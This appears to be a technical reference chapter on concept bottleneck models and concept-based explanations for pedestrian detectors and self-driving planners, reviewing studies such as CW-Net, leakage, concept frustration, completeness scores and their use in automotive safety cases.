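For a person at the kerb, the scores are 0.9 for the head, 0.8 for the torso and 0.2 for the legs. The total is 0.7, so *p* is 67 per cent. If the engineer can see both legs in the picture, she can change the leg score to 1 and recompute the output. The total rises to 3.1 and *p* to 96 per cent, so she knows the low leg score made the detector unsure.

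Every training image needs the correct output and a label for each concept. In joint training, the usual method, both parts of the model learn together by minimising

loss = *L*_output + λ*L*_concepts

*L*_output measures errors in the output, *L*_concepts measures errors in the concept scores, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. Some related models learn their concepts without labels, so people have to name them afterwards, as with a sparse autoencoder.

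With a CBM, the engineer can edit a concept score to see whether the output depends on it, which a probe can't show. But the part that turns the image into scores is still an ordinary neural network. If it gives a high torso score to any lit crosswalk, the engineer will read that the detector detected a torso even when there is none.

### Checking a detector's pedestrians for heads and legs

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses a concept bottleneck model to check another network's detections. The check crops each box where the detector reported an object, classifies the contents again, and raises an alarm if the two categories differ. The concepts for a person are head, arm, torso, leg and hand, and those for a car are wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate. If the detector reports a person but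 the check finds no body parts, an engineer can see why the two disagree.

The first version worked poorly on altered images, so the researchers added a filter that turns each colour picture into a map of edges largely unaffected by lighting. They then compared the two versions on photographs, some of which they had corrupted at medium strength. The table shows how often each version got the category right.

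| Images | Person, no filter (%) | Person, filter (%) | Car, no filter (%) | Car, filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.3 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Changed brightness | 33.9 | 85.7 | 64.9 | 88.8 |
| Fog | 34.6 | 84.7 | 69.4 | 87.3 |
| Blur | 35.2 | 75.2 | 70.0 | 81.7 |
| Snow | 35.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 77.9 |

A bottleneck evidently doesn't make a model robust. Without the filter, a change in brightness was enough to ruin recognition of people. Accuracy for people was between 33 and 35.3 per cent under all nine corruptions tested, which suggests that the model gave much the same answer whatever the picture showed.

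The version with the filter identified the individual concepts with 90.4 to 94.8 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each concept was, because a model that always answered "no" would be accurate for a rare concept.

Keser and colleagues also tested the check on two driving datasets. They report that without further training it could identify objects the detector had "hallucinated", and that after training on a few new examples it could identify false detections more generally. Like any monitor that works only from a detector's boxes, the check can't find a pedestrian the detector missed. It can also reject a pedestrian the detector correctly found. Its error rate on unaltered images was about one in eight. If it failed to recognise people at that rate, a car that discarded every rejected box would ignore about one in eight of the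 people its detector had found.

The check explains its own answer, not the detector's, because it doesn't use the detector's activations. An engineer who wants readable reasons for the detection would have to put the bottleneck inside the detector, as in the example with the head, torso and legs, and then decide how to handle people who don't fit the list. A person behind a parked car may have only their head visible. The woman who died in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and in the list above, a wheel counts as evidence of a car.

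### A bottleneck in a self-driving car

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, put a concept bottleneck called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) into a real vehicle. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026.

CW-Net explains a planner, not a perception system. Motional's perception system turns the sensor data into a description of the road users around the car. The planner uses this description, a map and a route to propose candidate paths. For each path *i*, it computes a list of activations **z**ᵢ that represents the path and the scene together. A final layer converts **z**ᵢ into a reward, which estimates how closely the path resembles human driving, and the planner chooses the path with the highest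 reward. The planner learned these rewards from 80 hours of expert driving.

Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two new ones:

rewardᵢ = *R*(*C*(**z**ᵢ))

*C* turns the activations into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and *R* computes the reward from those scores alone. The researchers froze the rest of the planner and trained the two layers together, *C* to predict scene-type labels and *R* to give the highest reward to the path the original planner chose. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data consisted of 130 million scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

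In the preprint's driving simulations, the car performed almost the same with CW-Net as without it, with results differing by less than 1 per cent on every measure. The concept scores were less accurate. On new scenes, their average recall was 77 per cent and their average precision was 23 per cent, so when CW-Net reported a concept, it matched the scene's label less than a quarter of the time.

Some of these disagreements could come from gaps in the labels. A car waiting behind a stopped lorry is both approaching a stopped vehicle and close to another vehicle. If the label named only one of these, CW-Net would appear to be wrong when it identified the other. The preprint's figures don't support MIT News's claim that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes concept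 classification errors in the published version's supplementary results too.

### The traffic cone and the cyclist

The researchers tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, and a screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the concept scores as percentages.

At one spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place, and its speed and the concept score followed almost the same course as before. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article for Motional, one of the study's senior authors, Tomov (2026), describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle.

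Removing the cone proved that the driver's explanation was wrong. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because the car would still have stopped in the same place if anything other than the cone were the cause. The researchers could have tested the concept's role directly by lowering its score by hand and checking whether the planner still stopped the car. That test would not have shown what had raised the score. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can report that a scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" but not why.

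In another case, the car stopped near parked vehicles just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high. When he moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on. This test isolates the cause less well than the cone test, because moving the car changes its view of everything around it. The researchers also used a variant of CW-Net for this case.

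The cyclist case is the most worrying of the three because the car seemed to work correctly. It stopped safely for the cyclist every time, yet the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver eventually noticed this and began switching on the self-driving system at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. A separate rule-based safety system had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

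An engineer who only counted safe stops would have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists. The concept score gave a reason to doubt this before anyone had traced the fault. But she might have found the same problem without concepts by recording how often the safety system overruled the planner. The screen also showed the planned path, so the concepts may have been a convenient warning but not the only possible one.

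The low score did not identify the faulty component either. It would have been just as low if the perception system had missed the cyclist, or if the planner had taken the cyclist into account but *C* had failed to learn the concept. The preprint suggests that CW-Net may have had too few training scenes with cyclists. To distinguish these cases, an engineer has to check the list of detected objects, then the planner's inputs, then the planned paths.

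For perception, the study therefore mainly shows that a correct detection is not enough, since the next component may not use it. It does not explain how Motional's perception system recognised the cyclist. An engineer could put a similar layer inside a perception network, but its concepts would have to describe what is in the image. The planner's labels for types of driving scene would help little.

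### Do people predict the car better?

For the preprint, the researchers ran an online study in which 120 participants watched video clips of the three situations. One group also saw CW-Net's explanation, and the other saw a generic explanation of similar complexity. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 (SD 1.63) with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 (SD 0.89) with the generic one.

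The researchers report the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

*d* = (5.46 − 3.37) / 1.32 ≈ 1.58

This is a large effect. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random control participant would have agreed more strongly with the mistaken belief than a random participant from the other group about 87 per cent of the time.

But the study measured whether people gave up a false belief, not whether they could predict what a car would do next. It also used only situations in which the driver had been wrong and CW-Net's concept was more accurate than the driver's belief. CW-Net's precision is 23 per cent, so its concept will sometimes be less accurate. A fair test would include such cases, to find out whether people also give up a correct belief when the screen shows a misleading concept.

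The *Nature* version includes other studies, which tested people's predictions. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that the explanations improved people's predictions, including for surprising events in the larger study. Neither The Rundown nor MIT News reports how large the improvement was.

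The 99-person study used recordings of a person driving on public roads, so participants saw the motion of a human driver, not the planner. Because the planner learned to imitate human drivers, its concepts could still help people anticipate that motion, but this is weaker evidence about a car that drives itself.

Nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown reports that the researchers call it a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, which would be a drawback in an emergency. Tomov adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so the explanations may have revealed more than they would in a finished product. There is better evidence that CW-Net helps engineers, who can treat a strange score as a hypothesis and test it, as the researchers did by removing the cone.

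### When a score carries more than its name

Kenny and colleagues correctly call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful, because the rewards depend only on the concept scores. But a score can contain more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage, and Sinha and Zhang consider it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled concepts.

Imagine a CBM that predicts whether someone is about to cross the road. Its only concept is "pedestrian present". In its training images, people at a crosswalk always cross and people elsewhere never do, and the four kinds of scene below are equally common:

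| Scene | Correct output | Score without leakage | Score with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at a crosswalk | Crossing | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Person, no crosswalk | Not crossing | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Empty crosswalk | Not crossing | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Empty road, no crosswalk | Not crossing | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Both sets of scores are above 0.5 exactly when there is a pedestrian, so the concept accuracy is 100 per cent either way. Without leakage, the model can't distinguish the first two scenes. Its best prediction is a 50 per cent probability of crossing in both, which gives an average output loss of 0.5 bits. With leakage, it can place its boundary at 0.8 and get every scene right.

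Joint training can reward this leakage. The concept loss is 0.014 bits without leakage and 0.333 bits with it, so the total loss is about 0.5 + 0.014λ without leakage and 0.333λ with it. The leaky scores have the lower total if λ is below about 1.6. A larger λ does not guarantee that leakage stops. The model could give scenes with people a score of 0.999 if the people are at a crosswalk and 0.99 if they are elsewhere, and give scenes without people scores of 0.001 and 0.01. The concept loss would then be only 0.008 bits, and a sufficiently sensitive output layer could still separate people at a crosswalk from people elsewhere.

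Suppose a person steps into the road at night, far from any crosswalk. The model gives "pedestrian present" a score of 0.7 and predicts no crossing. The engineer assumes the darkness lowered the score. She changes it to 1, and the output switches to "crossing", which seems to confirm her explanation. She collects more night images, but the model had detected the person, and the score was lower because there was no crosswalk.

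CW-Net's results are compatible with leakage. Its concept scores often disagreed with the labels, yet they contained enough information to reproduce the planner's driving almost exactly. The labels also describe types of scene, while *R* has to choose between several paths through the same scene. It can only do this using differences between the paths' concept scores, and a label for the whole scene doesn't determine what those differences should mean. The differences don't prove leakage, since a path towards a stopped car could reasonably score higher for "approaching stopped vehicle" than a path around it. But because the scores could leak, similar driving performance is not evidence that they measure the named concepts.

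An engineer can test for leakage by training a second output layer on the true concept labels instead of the model's scores, then comparing the accuracy of the two. In the example, knowing only whether a pedestrian is present allows at most 75 per cent accuracy in predicting crossings. The leaky model reaches 100 per cent, so its scores must carry other information. The test can miss a leak if the extra information doesn't improve the model's accuracy on the test images.

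Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example. But Sinha and Zhang report that a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with yes-or-no scores than with graded ones. This is surprising because rounding can only remove information from a score. A model with many concepts could still leak information through the combination of its rounded scores, for example by scoring "hand" as 1 whenever there was a crosswalk.

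### Concepts that the network guesses

A concept score can also be wrong in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal. Sinha and Zhang describe studies in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the CBM still scored the concept as present. The network that reported the bills of headless birds had the same weakness. Other researchers mapped which pixels affected each concept score and found that the scores depended on the background as well as the concept itself. The usual training loss doesn't tie a score to a particular place in the image.

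Faulty labels make this more likely. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, and some newer methods use language models to supply the labels. If the labeller marks "leg" for every picture of a person, including ones where a car hides the legs, the network learns to report legs whenever it recognises a person. The leg score then gives the same information as the final answer. The network would still have high concept accuracy on test images with the same faulty labels, so the engineer has to check some labels against the pictures.

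Corrections can be unreliable too. A standard CBM treats its concepts as independent, although heads and torsos usually appear together. An engineer who changes the head score from 0 to 1 and leaves the torso score at 0 may create a combination that no real image would produce. Some interventions on activations have the same problem.

Sinha and Zhang describe attacks that make small changes to an image to remove concepts from a CBM's explanation, add them, or do both, without changing the model's prediction. An auditor who compared only the predictions would not detect these attacks. Researchers have proposed defences, but the attacks show that a correct prediction does not guarantee that the concepts displayed with it are correct.

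### When the list is incomplete

A CBM's explanations can only use the concepts on its list. If the car on the test track had reacted to a mark on the road, CW-Net's explanation could not have included the mark without a concept for it. The nearest available concept might have been "approaching stopped vehicle".

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect some missing concepts. Suppose a model's list of concepts includes the car's distances from the left and right edges of the road. An engineer expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, as happens on a road of constant width. But if the road narrows at a construction site, both shrink at once. If the road's width isn't on the list, the two known concepts seem to behave inconsistently. Parisini and colleagues call this concept frustration.

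To look for it, they compare the directions of the known concepts in the activations with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds without labels. Two known concepts *A* and *B* and an unnamed direction *U* are frustrated if

sign(*s*(*A*, *B*)) ≠ sign(*s*(*A*, *U*) · *s*(*B*, *U*))

where *s* is a similarity between −1 and 1. In the example, the two distances might have a similarity of −0.5, and their similarities with a direction for "narrow road" might be −0.6 and −0.7. The product of the last two is 0.42, which is positive, while the first is negative, so the three are frustrated. The strength of the frustration is 0.42.

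Cosine similarity, the usual measure, counts all activations equally, including those that have no effect on the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a separate black-box model on the same task and weight the directions by how strongly they affect its output, using examples that this model is undecided about. Suppose only the first of two activations affects the output. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Their weighted similarity is 1, because a step along either one changes the output by the same amount.

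The researchers tested the method on a simulated search for treasure. The model's list of concepts included the distances to the North and South Poles along the surface, but not depth. Going deeper shortens both distances on a round Earth but affects neither on a flat one. In 50 simulations of each, frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth according to the weighted measure (*p* = 0.0054), but there was no significant difference according to the ordinary measure (*p* = 0.118).

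A low frustration score doesn't show that a list of concepts is complete. In the flat Earth example, the model still needs depth, because the task is to decide whether the treasure lies within a certain distance in three dimensions. The model has no concept for depth, but the method finds no frustration because depth doesn't affect the relation between the known concepts. Similarly, a pedestrian model could lack a concept for street lamps without any contradiction between heads and legs.

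Parisini and colleagues report that frustration makes CBMs less accurate and harder to interpret. In language and image tasks, adding the missing concept changed how the model represented its existing concepts and brought those representations closer to the directions found without labels. If this holds for driving, an engineer who adds "road width" to a concept list shouldn't assume that the old concepts still mean the same thing.

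### The price in accuracy

Forcing a decision through named concepts should reduce accuracy if the list omits something the task requires. The measured effects are small. CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1 per cent. Keser and colleagues' colour filter lowered scores on unaltered images by 1.9 percentage points for people and 1.1 for cars, but both versions they compared had a bottleneck, so these figures don't measure the bottleneck's effect. They also cite earlier work in which CBMs were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers.

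A small loss of accuracy is good news only if the scores don't leak. In the crossing example, the leaky model lost no accuracy, but its explanation was misleading. The version without leakage was right in only 75 per cent of scenes, but the engineer would have seen from its errors that her list was too short.

One remedy is to give the information missing from the named concepts its own path. Some models add unnamed concepts to the bottleneck, and others add a side channel that carries information from the image straight to the output. This removes one cause of leakage in the named scores. But the engineer can no longer be sure that the named concepts determine the output, and Parisini and colleagues note that the gain in accuracy comes at the expense of interpretability. To measure this loss, she can block the side channel and test the detector again. If it still finds nearly all pedestrians,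 it relies mainly on the named concepts, but if it finds few, it is effectively still a black box.

Other remedies keep the bottleneck but change how the model learns its concepts. Some models first separate the image into independent factors, such as shape and lighting, then match concepts to them. Others treat each concept as a range of probabilities rather than a fixed value, or arrange the concepts in a hierarchy to allow for relations between them.

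Sinha and Zhang compare ten designs on six properties, including protection against leakage and against small changes to the image. None has all six, and they count only four as protected against leakage. Their table records which problems each design addresses, but not how much it reduces them in a common test. They also say in the text that a design based on energy functions reduces leakage, but list it as unprotected in the table. An engineer who adopts one of these designs for a pedestrian detector would still have to measure the leakage herself, and cover a few heads and legs in the images to see whether the scores fall.

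## How much insight into a model's concepts is enough?

There seems to be no accepted threshold for how much engineers must know about a model's concepts before they rely on it. The published scope of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), does not cover the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, so the document probably does not set a common threshold for concepts. A draft dated August 2024 has a clause on designing metrics and thresholds, which may offer manufacturers guidance on setting their own.

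Researchers haven't agreed on how much insight into a model's concepts is enough. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to measure it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) still listed the lack of an accepted, rigorous definition among the field's challenges. Several groups have proposed criteria, but an explanation can satisfy one group's and fail another's.

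### What the published criteria measure

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) say an explanation should be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to change the model's behaviour. In one example, they trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and selected a blue jay's wing in a photograph. The strongest feature there was also active on blue feathers in other pictures. When they reduced that feature, the classifier's answer changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

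An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so the researchers calculated its error and added it back after changing the feature:

**h**′ = **ĥ**′ + (**h** − **ĥ**)

Here **h** is the original list of activations, **ĥ** is the SAE's reconstruction, and **ĥ**′ is the reconstruction with the changed feature. The test is clean because only the chosen feature changes. But the error term preserves everything the SAE's reconstruction leaves out, so the test would work equally well if the features covered only a small part of what the model uses. An explanation can therefore meet all three criteria for blue feathers and leave the rest of the model unexplained. Most of the evidence is also from individual examples, and the researchers had to look for suitable features by hand.

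Doshi-Velez and Kim judge an explanation by whether it helps people. The strongest test measures performance on a real task, such as whether engineers find more of a detector's faults with the explanation than without it. An easier test gives people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output for a new image. The easiest test involves no people and measures a proxy for usefulness, such as how few concepts the explanation contains. This proxy is informative only if earlier studies with people have linked it to usefulness. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, also want explanations to be relevant to a human audience, and add that they should describe the model accurately.

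Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanation unnecessary if a system's mistakes are harmless, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system well enough in practice to trust it. They think explanation becomes necessary when the problem statement is incomplete, which is different from being uncertain. For example, an engineer can calculate the uncertainty in a miss rate estimated from 200 night scenes, but she can't calculate what is missing from an incomplete list of dangerous scenes.

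### The completeness score

None of these criteria measures how much of a model's performance a set of concepts can account for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this:

completeness = (*A*_concepts − *A*_chance) / (*A*_model − *A*_chance)

*A*_model is the accuracy of the full model, *A*_chance is the accuracy of guessing, and *A*_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone. To estimate *A*_concepts, the researchers measure how closely each part of an image matches each concept's direction in the activations. They train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from these scores, then feed the rebuilt activations through the model's remaining layers, which are unchanged, so the result is specific to this model.

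If the full model is right on 92 per cent of a balanced set of frames, guessing on 50 per cent and the concepts alone on 85 per cent, then

completeness = (85 − 50) / (92 − 50) = 0.83

The share of a model's concepts on a list is a poor guide to the share of its behaviour the list explains. For a network that judged whether film reviews were positive, Yeh and colleagues reached a score of 0.97 with four concepts. But suppose a model's answer flips whenever any one of ten independent concepts appears or disappears, and each is present half of the time. A list of nine concepts would then score zero, because the tenth can always reverse the answer, so knowing the other nine is no better than guessing.

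A high completeness score doesn't mean that anyone can understand the concepts. An engineer could declare every activation to be a concept and get a completeness of 1 without learning anything. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, that concept scores are complete if they are enough to rebuild the activations exactly, whatever they represent. Completeness also doesn't mean that the concepts are good reasons. In an animal classifier, Yeh and colleagues found a concept for grass that mattered for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A complete list may well contain shortcuts, which makes it useful to someone looking for them.

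Another limitation, noted by Kůr and colleagues, is that the score compares the concepts' predictions with the correct labels rather than with the model's outputs. Suppose a pedestrian detector and the concepts alone are each right on 92 per cent of frames, so completeness is 1. If their mistakes fall on different frames, they disagree on 16 per cent of frames, including every frame on which the detector fails, and the concepts therefore account for none of its failures. Kůr and colleagues instead measure how well the concepts can reproduce the model's outputs, right or wrong, which is a better measure for studying failures.

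### Where the missing 0.17 may be

In the example with a completeness of 0.83, the full detector would get 9,200 of 10,000 frames right and the concepts alone would get 8,500 right, so there are at least 700 frames that only the full detector gets right. Unless the small network performed poorly, the detector uses something on those frames that isn't on the list. If 100 of the 10,000 frames show a person in the dark, away from any crosswalk, those 700 could include all 100 or none of them.

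A higher score might not help. If the concepts alone got 9,100 frames right, completeness would be 0.98, but the remaining 100 frames could be exactly the dangerous ones. An average can hide such a weakness in practice too. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and rebuilt its activations from concepts found by an existing method, CRAFT. The network then recognised only 40 per cent of the trains. Their own method, which also penalises changes in the model's predictions while it looks for concepts, kept accuracy at 100 per cent for every class in the comparison.

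Bhusal and colleagues explain that the later layers can magnify a small error in the rebuilt activations. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on this:

error in the output ≤ *L* × error in the activations

*L* is the largest factor by which the remaining layers can magnify a change. This is a guarantee, but both errors are root-mean-square averages over many images. An average error of 0.1 over 10,000 frames could come from an error of 1 on 100 frames and none on the others.

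Yeh and colleagues also define completeness for each class separately. For a pedestrian detector, she should calculate it for the dangerous condition as well. Suppose that on a balanced set of dark scenes without a crosswalk, the detector classifies 80 per cent of frames correctly, and predictions from the concepts alone are correct on 56 per cent. Relative to the detector's accuracy in those scenes, completeness is (56 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.20, compared with 0.83 overall.

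### Concepts as evidence in a safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "this detector is acceptably safe at night", into narrower claims that evidence can support. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*, Schwalbe (2022) observes that many safety requirements come from knowledge that people express in words, for example that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. A pedestrian detector has no output for eyes, so engineers can't check this rule from its bounding boxes. Schwalbe therefore trains small linear probes to find such concepts in the activations of object detectors.

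The probes support the claim that a detector encodes body parts that matter for recognising people. Schwalbe also uses them to check that the representation of a body part stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the person's size. This is evidence of stability only for the property that varied. Neither result shows that the detector uses the body parts to recognise people.

In another application, a readable set of rules takes the probes' outputs and imitates the detector's decisions with high fidelity. An assessor can inspect these rules for anything absurd. But the rules may use a concept that merely correlates with the one the detector relies on, so they support claims about what the detector will decide, but not about how it decides.

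Schwalbe's third application monitors whether a detector obeys rules in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. In a common version of fuzzy logic, if *a* and *b* are the truth values of A and B, the truth of "if A, then B" is

min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*)

If the probe for an eye gives 0.9 and the detector's score for a pedestrian at that spot is 0.2, the rule "if there is an eye, there is a pedestrian" has a truth value of only 0.3, which could trigger an alarm even if the detector reports no box. Schwalbe reports that this kind of monitoring uncovered a substantial number of errors. This result supports the claim that the system will detect some of its mistakes, as long as the layer the probe reads still encodes the person.

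Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built the concepts into the model instead. Their group, which includes researchers from Fraunhofer IKS, trained a CBM to recognise German traffic signs. The intended use is an assistant that hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign. Such a sign is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol. The researchers linked the concepts to four claims in a general safety case for machine learning:

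| Claim in the safety case | What the concepts contribute |
|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | A unique set of concepts describes each type of sign |
| The design suits the task | Engineers can inspect the concepts and impose rules, such as "exactly one shape" |
| Tests show the required performance | Separate targets for finding a roadwork sign's colour, border, shape and symbol |
| The system catches weaknesses in operation | An alarm if the concepts break a rule |

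The concepts clearly improve the specification because they describe what a roadwork sign looks like instead of only naming it. This benefit doesn't depend on how well the network learns. Using the concepts lowered accuracy to an average of 97.34 per cent over 50 training runs, compared with 99.06 per cent for an ordinary network.

The evidence for catching weaknesses in operation is much weaker. The best CBM misclassified one roadwork sign as "yield" because it detected the colour, border and shape but not the symbol. The concepts show what went wrong, but a white triangle with a red border breaks none of the researchers' rules, so this dangerous mistake would not have triggered the alarm. The researchers also propose measuring an error's severity by counting the wrong concepts. The roadwork sign scores 1, the lowest possible value for an error, while a blurred ice warning misclassified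 as "keep right" scores 7. The count reflects how badly the model misread the sign more than how much harm the error could do.

They also checked whether the labels and the concepts agreed. Of 12,630 test images, 12,288 had the right label and entirely correct concepts, and 285 had the wrong label and at least one wrong concept. No image had the wrong label despite correct concepts, but this was fairly easy to achieve, because each type of sign has its own fixed pattern of yes-or-no concepts and the second part of the model only has to learn 43 patterns. The other 57 images had the right label despite a wrong concept, such as a red border on a sign that had none. The researchers consider these cases particularly worrying, since an ordinary accuracy test would count them as successes.

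The argument therefore supports the step from concepts to label well, but it supports the step from image to concepts much less. Costa de Araujo and colleagues concede that the concept predictor can still be considered a black box. They also expect pedestrians to be much harder than traffic signs, because a pedestrian's features are more subtle.

### Different decisions need different evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the need for explanation depends on the time available, whether the question concerns one case or the model in general, and what is missing from the problem statement. Regulators may see it similarly, since the machine learning guidance in EASA's *Concept Paper* has a section on proportionality and the "modulation of objectives". According to the trade publication All About Industries, ISO/PAS 8800 does not allow engineers to reduce AI safety to a single metric.

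The amount of insight required should depend on how it will be used, because a wrong explanation does more harm in some uses than in others. An alarm may need no explanation. An engineer who repairs a detector based on a wrong explanation can try again once a good test exposes the mistake. But if an assessor approves a vehicle based on a wrong explanation, every car goes on the road with the mistake.

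The following table is this reference's own synthesis, not taken from a standard or study. "Stability" means a finding still holds when conditions or software change. The row on approval applies only if the safety case relies on claims about concepts. A manufacturer with enough evidence of measured performance may not need such claims.

| Decision | Encoding | Use | Completeness | Stability | Human understanding |
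|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | A failure signal is enough | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the alarm rates | Only of how to respond |
| Repair a fault | Helps to locate it | Needed for the suspected cause | Not needed | Needed for the repair | Engineers must be able to act on the cause |
| Approve a use | Needed for each concept in the safety case | Needed for each concept in the safety case | Needed in the dangerous conditions | Needed across the approved conditions | Assessors must be able to check the argument |
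| Investigate an accident | Helps to locate the fault | Needed in the recorded scene | Needed only to exclude other causes | Needed for small changes to the scene | Investigators must be able to defend the finding |

### A pedestrian detector at night

Suppose a detector's score for a pedestrian, before the sigmoid, is −3 on an empty road at night. A person adds 4 and crosswalk stripes add 2. In fog, the person adds only 2. The detector reports a pedestrian if the final score is above 0.5. The engineer doesn't know any of this, but she can measure the scores:

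| Scene | Clear night | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Empty crosswalk | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Person, no crosswalk | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Person on a crosswalk | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The detector is right in all four scenes on a clear night, so a test that only counts correct outputs would reveal no problem. But in fog, it misses the person who is away from the crosswalk.

If she only wants an alarm, she can train a failure monitor and claim that it catches nine out of ten of the detector's misses. She tests it on staged night scenes, with and without crosswalks, in different weather. A lower catch rate for people on foggy roads would count against the claim, even if the average was good. The car could slow down when the monitor raises an alarm, even though she still wouldn't know why the detector misses people.

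To **repair** the detector, she needs to know whether the stripes affect its score. She adds stripes to images of otherwise identical roads and finds that they raise the score by 2. A person raises it by 4 on a clear night and by 2 in fog. She could have discovered this in clear weather, before the detector missed anyone, because the size of the effect shows the dependence even when the outputs are correct. She then retrains the detector on people away from crosswalks and in fog, and repeats the edits on new scenes. If stripes still raise the score by about 2, the repair has failed. If their effect disappears, the detector may still have started to rely on something else, such as reflections on wet tarmac.

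**Approval** requires the most. Suppose the safety case claims that the repaired detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians on urban roads at night, and that it responds to the person and not to the surroundings. The miss rate needs its own test, for example 3,000 staged encounters without a miss. The claim about concepts needs the following evidence:

| Evidence | Test | Result that counts against the claim | What stays unknown |
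|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | A probe for people, on paired night images from an unfamiliar town | Much lower accuracy away from crosswalks | Whether the detector uses what the probe reads |
| Use | Adding and removing the person, the stripes and the lamp, in images and in activations | Stripes or lamp shift the score by more than a preset limit | The effect of cues she didn't edit |
| Completeness | Predicting the detector's own outputs from the named concepts, in dark scenes without a crosswalk | Much worse predictions than at crosswalks | What the missing cue is |
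| Stability | The same tests in fog and rain, and after every software update | The miss rate or the effect of the stripes exceeds its limit | Conditions outside the tests |
| Human understanding | Assessors predict which new scenes the detector will miss | They do no better than assessors without the concept evidence | Whether they would notice a misleading explanation |

She should set the limits before she sees the results, because otherwise she could interpret almost any outcome as a success. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls more broadly for rigour in such studies. If the detector fails only the tests in fog, she can keep the safety case and limit the approval to clear nights, since her evidence supports that narrower claim.

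Now suppose a car with the original detector has hit a person on a foggy road without a crosswalk. To investigate, engineers run the same software version on the recorded images, and the detector gives the person a score of 0.27. Either adding crosswalk stripes or removing the fog raises the score to 0.73. Each change alone would have been enough for the detector to report her, so it would be misleading to name fog or the missing crosswalk as the only cause. If adding stripes had left the score at 0.27, that would have been evidence against the claim that the detector's dependence on crosswalks contributed to the miss. The experiment doesn't show whether the car would have braked in time. The edits may also have introduced cues of their own, so the engineers should repeat them with slight variations.

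### Can a finite list rule out an unknown shortcut?

A search with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can add cues to an engineer's list, but it can't prove that the list is complete. Engineers should therefore never claim in a safety case that they have named everything a detector responds to.

But the same objection applies to every finite set of test scenes. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that nobody can list all the scenarios in which a complex system may fail. If engineers had to rule out every unknown fault, they could not approve any detector, no matter how they tested it. A safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable for a stated use, and limiting how often an unknown shortcut changes the output can be enough to show that.

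Suppose the engineer builds a simple model that predicts the detector's output from the named concepts. She tests it on 3,000 new scenes drawn at random from the approved conditions, and it agrees with the detector every time. By the rule of three, she can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree in fewer than one such scene in 1,000. The detector may still have a shortcut that isn't on her list, but in these conditions the shortcut rarely makes its output differ from what the simple model predicts.

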